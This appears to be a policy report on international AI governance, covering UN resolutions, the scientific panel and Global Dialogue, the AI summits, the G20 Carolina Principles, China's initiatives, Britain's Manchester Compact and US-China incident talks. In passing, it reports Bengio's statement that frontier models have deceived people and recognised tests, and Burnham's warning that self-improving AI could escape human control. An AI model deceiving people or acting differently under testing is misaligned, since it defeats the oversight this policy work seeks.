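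China's resolution also addresses trade, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked proposed American limits on investment in Chinese AI at the time. Chinese diplomats can quote the resolution's phrase against such limits. The United States accepted the wording, presumably because it named no country and was not binding.

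The Chinese text encourages governments to include AI in their development plans "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", but only "where appropriate and in line with their national circumstances and priorities". The G20's digital ministers had used a similar qualification in 2020.

### The call to "refrain from or cease"

Paragraph 5 of the American resolution goes further than anything in the Chinese one. In it, the UN General Assembly calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that is "impossible" to run without breaking international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called in 2021 for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law.

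The word "impossible" rules out almost nothing, because nearly any system has some lawful use. The cameras in the Moscow metro might help police find a lost child, so Russia can say that compliance is possible and that the arrest of the protester Nikolay Glukhin was at worst a misuse. The phrase "undue risks" covers more systems. A network that scans every passenger threatens privacy and freedom of assembly even when the police behave well, and the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in Glukhin's case would support calling that risk undue. But each government decides for itself which risks are undue, and no court or committee hears complaints under the resolution.

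The one real strength of paragraph 5 is that it makes no exception for states' national priorities or circumstances. The next paragraph, which lists safeguards such as testing and risk assessment, applies only "in line with their national priorities and circumstances". A diplomat who wants to argue that mass surveillance suits local conditions would find no support in the wording of paragraph 5.

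Autocratic governments joined the consensus anyway. They seem to have judged that the clause would not constrain them, and so far they have been right, since it is hard to name a camera network that any of them has switched off because of it. They had already accepted a more demanding text, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which, unlike the Assembly's clause, names specific uses.

The clause makes it harder for a government that let it pass to claim that human rights law has nothing to do with its AI systems. Campaigners for a ban on a use such as live face recognition at protests can present the ban as a way of applying a rule that every UN member has already let pass. This argument helps in countries where judges or journalists can hold the government to account, but it helps very little in Russia.

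### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to add a sentence against UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the General Assembly not consider the amendment and won by 143 votes to 7. Western governments could not have assembled that majority alone, and the vote suggests that African support matters more at the UN than a further G7 statement.

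The Compact is more specific than paragraph 5 in one respect, because in it governments promised to refrain from shutting down the internet. Anyone can see when a government breaks this promise, but Tanzania still shut down the internet on the day of its election in October 2025.

The Compact promised two new AI institutions that the Secretary-General's expert advisory body had recommended: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It left most of the details to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. The Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

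Countries took familiar positions in the negotiations. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted robust help with building capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union had pressed for scientific independence and for a Dialogue open to companies and civil society.

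The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year in Geneva or New York, and human rights is one of its set themes, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The two ambassadors who chair it write a summary in their own name, and governments do not negotiate a declaration. This spares diplomats weeks of argument over wording, but it also means that no government commits to anything by attending.

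Both institutions deal only with non-military AI, so they cover police cameras but not autonomous weapons. The division is less clear in practice, because an army's intelligence service can buy the same face-recognition software as a city police force and use it on the same crowd.

### The scientific panel

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, Guterres proposed a list, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. No country may have more than two members. IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists one member each from Iran,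 Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States has two.

Each year the panel must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Resolution 79/325 asks for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts could therefore report that face recognition keeps people away from demonstrations, but they could not recommend a ban. They have no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. But governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel, so they have no formal way to strike out a finding they dislike.

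On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on what should have been a routine appointment of the artificial intelligence panel's members. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

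Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The objection reveals a weakness in the panel's design, because a promise to serve in a personal capacity is less reliable from someone who works for an autocratic state. But one such member among 40 can do only limited damage, particularly if the panel publishes its rules on evidence and disagreement, as Britain urged. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". If the panel agrees, it will have less time for questions that China would find awkward.

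In a preliminary report finished in June 2026, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through misuse, and that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told delegates in Geneva that frontier models had proved able to deceive people and to recognise tests. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that the report acknowledged a growing gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks. China and Russia both voted to appoint the panel's experts, so a negotiator can quote the panel's warnings to either government without citing an American company or a Western agency.

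### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part.

Governments mostly raised the same themes they had been pressing in New York. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke about closing the gap between countries with and without AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Russia stressed "sovereign equality" and access to AI without discrimination, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*, and mentioned the "Friends of AI", a group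 that includes both Russia and Zambia. Finland's minister warned that concentrated technological power creates dependence.

Guterres gave the most ambitious speech. His four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, and he wanted common methods for testing frontier systems. He also proposed that companies pledge to test any system a child can access and to stop their models from producing sexual images of children. Although the meeting was about civilian AI, he again called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

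His red lines were less strict than the term implies. In justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide", he said, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Human officers decided to arrest both Glukhin and Robert Williams, the Detroit man whom software had wrongly matched to a thief. A rule that a person must make the final decision would not have protected either man, and a state can follow it while running a very large surveillance system.

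The co-chairs' summary is weaker still. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where López and Tammsaar saw agreement emerging: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need to cooperate. None of the four is a red line or a prohibited use. The co-chairs wrote that respecting and protecting human rights, and protecting children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than the Assembly's 2024 statement that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout that life cycle, because a government can consider a right and then override it.

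The change of verb may just be loose drafting in a text that nobody negotiated. Tammsaar himself warned that AI could serve "coercive purposes" in the wrong hands, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. But even without a formal consensus rule, chairs who want to report agreement among 163 delegations will tend to choose words that the most reluctant can accept. The emphasis on children fits this explanation, since almost no government will defend harming them.

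A second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. It inherits the question of red lines, along with Guterres's testing standards and his plan for a global fund to give poorer countries computing power and training. The Assembly is due to review the whole Compact at the session that begins in September 2027. Unlike the Dialogue, that review could produce a text for governments to adopt.

### What civil society groups wanted

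Rights groups had asked for much more. Before the meeting, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) urged governments to commit to enforceable red lines and asked the co-chairs to include them in the official outcome. The British-based group proposed banning biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. It argued that bans would create no new obligations because these uses already fail the tests in human rights law.

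That is a good way to present a ban to a government that has ratified the relevant treaties. It works less well with China, which has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also leaves the hardest part unresolved, because governments that accept the proportionality test still disagree about which systems fail it.

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) also wanted the Dialogue to recommend prohibited uses. It complained that earlier summits had focused too narrowly on "AI safety" and asked for attention to harms that people in poorer countries already suffer, including exploitation of the workers who label data and online violence against women. The panel's warning about catastrophic harm, however, supports a focus on safety. The Dialogue has little time for both because it meets for only two days a year, but a government worried about runaway AI and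 a group worried about police cameras can at least agree that companies and ministries should disclose the AI systems they run.

Some governments share the groups' concerns. Before the meeting, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promise to protect rights on the internet, issued a joint statement with outside experts. The statement named unlawful surveillance and censorship among the risks of AI, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. Those states could propose their own Assembly resolution listing prohibited uses. They would probably not get the unanimous support seen in 2024, and they would find out which governments were willing to vote against it.

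### Governments that oppose a UN role

The United States wrote the Assembly's first resolution on AI and is now the main opponent of further work there. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* recounts that it let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, then opposed the Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before its September launch. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption.

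This misdescribes the panel and the Dialogue. The panel summarises research, the Dialogue holds a two-day meeting, and neither can regulate a company. The American delegate also told the Assembly to return to its "core missions", including human rights, which is one of the Dialogue's themes. Her government's absence from the work also hurts rights advocates, because the state that sponsored the call to "refrain from or cease" is no longer pressing others to honour it.

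The United States has better reason to worry about who can gather a majority. In late November 2026, Russia submitted its own AI resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft therefore went to the full Assembly with the support of fewer than half of the states that took part.

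Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to a Russian state media report (Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). The European Union, which had welcomed the panel, voted against the draft. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Much of the opposition was therefore to how Russia proceeded rather than to a UN role, and not all 57 governments that voted against the draft share the American position.

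The abstentions may matter more for planning the next text. Zambia, Russia's partner in the Friends of AI, was one of the 47 countries that abstained. It complained that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue in New York.

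## Negotiating at summits, in the G20 and in rival blocs

Governments that find the United Nations too slow can hold a smaller meeting. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park less than five months later. A host can choose the guests and invite company executives as well as ministers. It can also ask for a political promise instead of a treaty, so no parliament has to ratify the result.

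These advantages matter for AI because companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce agreements to the least that every government will accept. But smaller meetings usually need consensus too. They can reach stronger agreements only if the host leaves out the governments that would object, and those governments then make no commitments. The next host can also change the agenda.

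### The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 88 countries and international organisations |
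| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Main promises | Study frontier risks together | Link national safety institutes; companies to publish safety frameworks | Widen access to AI and limit its environmental cost | Share tools, skills and examples of useful AI |
| Safety and human rights | Warns of "catastrophic" harm; lists human rights among the issues to address | Names weapons and evasion of human oversight as risks; supports human rights | Notes earlier safety pledges; mentions human rights law | Calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; access is the main theme |
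| Carried out | A scientific report; government tests of some models | A network of institutes; about a dozen company frameworks by early 2025 | A foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million pledged | Left to voluntary initiatives |

None of the four texts bans any use of AI.

Sunak left China out of the Bletchley agreement on testing AI models before release, which listed only ten countries and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of the summit sometimes overstate what China accepted. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the meeting "a major diplomatic breakthrough" and incorrectly wrote that China had joined the testing commitment. He led the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised Britain on the summit.

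The delegates also disagreed about what to discuss. According to Cuéllar, some worried that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from bias, disinformation and lost jobs, while others wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. Later hosts, especially France and India, spent more time on these concerns, which brought in more signatories but left less time for frontier risks.

Company attendance mattered most in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. China's government signed nothing in Seoul, so a summit can get a promise from a company even when its government would refuse to make one.

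Making a company keep its Seoul pledge is harder than getting it to sign. By early 2025 about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks, including G42 but not Zhipu. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published full safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later wrote a letter accusing the company of breaking its pledge. Google denied this. No regulator or court could act on the pledge.

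### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The French hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's name, calling it the AI Action Summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a meeting about accelerating AI, where enthusiasm for significant regulation seemed to have waned. The final statement called for AI that was open, inclusive and sustainable as well as safe, and supported cooperation through the United Nations.

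That was still too much for the United States. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also warned governments against working with authoritarian regimes, which he said had used AI for surveillance and propaganda. China signed the statement, including its reference to human rights law, so Vance had some reason to doubt that signatures meant much. But he didn't propose stricter text on surveillance instead.

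Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text did too little. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The complaint did not extend to human rights. Days later, ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

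A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures, the same week its delegate rejected global governance of AI. The American government seems willing to endorse general principles as long as they don't create an institution that could apply them.

### A scientific report and a network of testers

The summits' most lasting results are technical. At Bletchley, governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on AI risks. An interim version of the resulting International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, including China, have nominated members of the report's advisory panel, but the United States did not back the second edition.

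The report covers general-purpose AI and recommends no policies. That makes it easier for rival governments to accept, but also lets them accept it without changing anything. Its future is less certain now that Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which has a mandate from the General Assembly. The report can still go into more technical detail on frontier models, since the UN panel has to cover subjects ranging from jobs to development.

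Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, as governments had discussed doing with new models at Bletchley. A wider network began in San Francisco that November, adding Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Members have run joint exercises to find out why the same model can get different results in different countries' tests.

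China is not a member. Chinese research bodies formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

The network has survived a shift in political mood by dropping "safety" from its name. The American institute did the same in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain coordinating it. Its members still compare testing methods, but they have no power to stop a model's release, and their access to unreleased models depends largely on the companies' consent.

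### The Carolina Principles

Unlike the AI summits, the G20 has a fixed membership, which includes the United States, China and Russia. But its chair changes every year, and the agenda can change too. In November 2025 the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg linked AI to inclusive development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States did not attend the summit. It took over the presidency in December with "limiting regulatory burdens" among its themes, according to the announcement quoted in the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026).

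Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada argued for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk joined by video. The Reuters journalists Rozen and Whittington pointed out that US goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American.

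The ministers issued a joint statement and a separate set of "Carolina Principles". G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) asks governments to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. It also asks them to consider what they lose by delaying a technology. Neither document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles do. A country that decides it needs an AI regulator can create one without contradicting the principles.

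The prepared remarks of White House adviser Michael Kratsios for the meeting, reported by GDN Online, used slightly firmer wording. They said members would "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, which suggests a limit, whereas "focus" suggests a priority. The United States won support for its general approach but did not get its main request in writing.

Kratsios said that a working group had finalised the principles over a few months, and that adopting them would not oblige countries to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the consensus "no small feat" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*). China and Russia could accept the text while giving up almost nothing. Both documents call on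 members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. The American government wanted to keep international bodies away from American companies, but Beijing and Moscow can use the same words to reject criticism of how they use AI at home.

China even accepted a passage about removing involuntary technology-transfer requirements, which the United States has long complained about in Chinese trade policy. The passage also covers "unnecessary" rules that keep data inside a country, but each government can decide that its own rules are necessary.

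TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* suggests that China signed for tactical reasons, because both superpowers gain from weak outside constraints on their AI companies. That may be part of the reason, though China was not endorsing deregulation at home. The simpler explanation is that the text left it free to keep regulating its own developers heavily.

Human rights fared worse than safety regulation. Neither document uses the phrase "human rights". Both refer instead to "fundamental freedoms", and the principles describe these as members' existing commitments, which leaves out anything a state never accepted. The word "safety" does not appear in the Carolina Principles and appears only once in the joint statement, in a passage on comparing product data across borders. But the ministers acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI principles, so a diplomat can still cite their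 language on human rights.

The guest list also affected the result. News agencies such as IANS, in *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), reported a consensus of the whole group, but the texts were issued only on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The United States had announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa, the previous chair, to meetings during its presidency.

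The principles now go to G20 leaders, who meet from 14 December at President Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Stan argues that agreed G20 language matters even though nobody can enforce it, because governments cite it when they make domestic policy. If the leaders adopt the sentence on sovereignty, opponents of stronger international oversight will be able to quote heads of government as well as ministers.

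### China's initiatives

China sent its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, to Chapel Hill, where he met separately with the heads of the American and Russian delegations. He called for a fair global system of AI governance with broad consensus, and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also presented open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between countries. China endorsed a document directing each country to write its own policy, but it continued to promote a common framework.

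That framework began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. It is a statement of Chinese policy rather than an agreement with members. It calls on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A government could use that language to object to a foreign state interfering in its elections, but also to a service based abroad that lets its citizens read banned news.

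The initiative is much vaguer on rights. It mentions "the rights and interests of humanity", which protects people as a whole but gives no individual a claim against the state. A Chinese company that sold cameras to another country's police could follow the initiative by obeying that country's laws, however repressive. The initiative is closer to Western texts on safety, where it calls for tests based on levels of risk and for AI to always remain under human control.

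In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan covers computing infrastructure, open-source software, shared standards, energy use and safety assessments, and its principles include respect for sovereignty. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Much of it appeals to governments that want to use AI but cannot afford to develop it.

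Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It had no members or charter yet, and China said it would work out the rules with countries that wanted to join. Xi promoted the idea that November at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea.

A permanent organisation could do things that a yearly summit cannot, such as paying for training or computing power. That would attract poorer countries such as Zambia. It could also give China influence over technical standards, and so over which companies' equipment poorer countries buy. A democracy thinking of joining would need to know from the charter who appoints the staff, how members vote, whether civil society groups can attend, and whether the organisation may examine how its members use AI. Xi's initiative stresses non-interference, which suggests that the charter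 would not allow such examination.

Chan and Alden of the London School of Economics warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt trade in AI. They also see a risk that new bodies will lack substance. But some countries do not fit neatly into either camp. Brazil, India and Indonesia, like China and Russia, belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose leaders called in July 2025 for the UN to have the central role in AI governance. All three had also signed the Bletchley Park declaration.

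### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to return the group's attention to AI safety. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain's ties with the United States, the European Union and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). By 30 November he sounded more urgent, telling a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

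The same day he called for countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
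4. AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and "bad actors" cannot get hold of it.

These headings are not yet commitments. The AI Security Institute has about a week to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. The standards must specify what counts as an incident, who chooses the independent experts and what happens when an expert finds a developer unprepared. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would let governments without their own testers take part. Negotiations would continue through the British presidency.

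Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. G20 texts require consensus, so either government could block an agreement. Britain cannot easily pressure them, because it lacks America's leverage over the leading companies and has a smaller market than the EU or China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, names two more obstacles, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

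The American obstacle is mainly institutional. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says the president accepts some of the risks. An international inspectorate would almost certainly fail, but the third guardrail does not need one, because each country could send its own testers into its own companies and share the results. Britain can also use the Carolina Principles, which it has already endorsed and which allow new regulation for novel problems that existing law cannot handle. An AI system that improves itself without human direction is a highly novel problem.

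China will probably find the first guardrail easy to accept, since Xi's initiative already says that AI must stay under human control. The second and third are harder because the government may not tell the public about incidents that Chinese companies report to it, and Chinese experts who are independent of a company may not be independent of the Communist Party. Burnham also said that "elected governments" should shape AI's future, which he would have to leave out of any text he wants China to sign.

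The guardrails do little to protect human rights. Like Guterres's red lines, they would let police scan a peaceful march as long as humans stayed in charge, and police are unlikely to consider themselves bad actors. Britain could add a clause on surveillance, but China would probably demand its removal, and the United States kept human rights out of the Chapel Hill texts. If the aim is to prevent loss of control, a short compact on that alone has a better chance. Britain would then need to seek limits on surveillance elsewhere, for instance through the Council of Europe's treaty.

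Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids burdening British companies with rules that other countries might not adopt. But it also means Britain will ask other governments to guarantee independent checks without setting an example, since its own law does not yet require them.

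If the United States or China refuses, Britain could open the compact to willing countries and ask companies to sign directly, as South Korea and Britain did in Seoul. Burnham has already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A pledge by companies could cover most frontier models even if the United States did not sign, but it would have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

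A text that fails in 2027 might still be useful later. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a serious AI crisis could make governments willing to accept rules they now reject, provided that someone has already prepared "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks. The paper recommends that these frameworks include red lines agreed in advance. Britain's four guardrails would need considerable work to serve as red lines, because none of them yet prohibits any specific act by a state or company.

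## Finding what rival powers can agree on

The United States and China can each block a G20 text such as Britain's compact, so what they will accept from each other matters to other countries too. Since 2023 their leaders have endorsed one joint sentence on nuclear weapons and promised each other regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have published very little about how the talks or the channel would work.

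### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department represented the United States, while a diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

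Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement, so neither can plausibly deny making it. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give anything up.

The Lima sentence, though, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Under the Lima wording, software could still judge whether a missile is on its way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to think might simply approve it.

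AI returned to the agenda during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Beforehand, President Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "fearmongering" tactic to help America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But in talks the weekend before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The leaders then adopted a version of it.

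Each government then published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same two items with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House said the next exchange would occur "by" November, and China said "in" November.

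The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes as Trump's preferred name for AI. China's list never uses it. The White House may use the term only as a courtesy to Trump, one that Beijing did not extend. But the difference could matter in practice because neither government defined its term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read the American term that way could treat a serious accident with an ordinary model as outside the channel. "AI incident", by contrast, could cover almost anything, including a chatbot that insults the Communist Party.

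### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange.

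Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI followed:

- The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.
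- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

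None of the three mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or terms for the incident channel. The leaders did discuss AI in November, so they loosely kept their promise. It is unclear whether the working exchange Bessent had described also took place, and neither leader mentioned a result.

Bessent's military agreement would go well beyond the Lima sentence if China confirmed it, but the Chinese readout doesn't mention it. Bessent also described its scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then only as "major" operations. Being "involved" in a decision is a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is still "involved". Until both governments publish the same wording, as they did after Lima, other negotiators can't safely build on the agreement.

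The talks survived a new dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Similar restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump restated his opposition to global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems willing to accept a telephone line to Beijing if it is not called regulation. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

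### What an incident channel needs

A channel needs agreed rules to be useful. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarizes his argument and identifies the many details that officials had not released.

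| What the governments need to settle | What they have made public |
|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Only the phrases "AI incidents" and "SI incidents" |
| Threshold for reporting one | Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents; the American proposal concerned those that could affect national security |
| Named contacts | Nothing |
| What a message may contain | Nothing |
| Duty to respond | Nothing |

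The definition must specify whether the channel covers only accidents or also theft and deliberate misuse. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording is still broad, but a duty officer could apply it.

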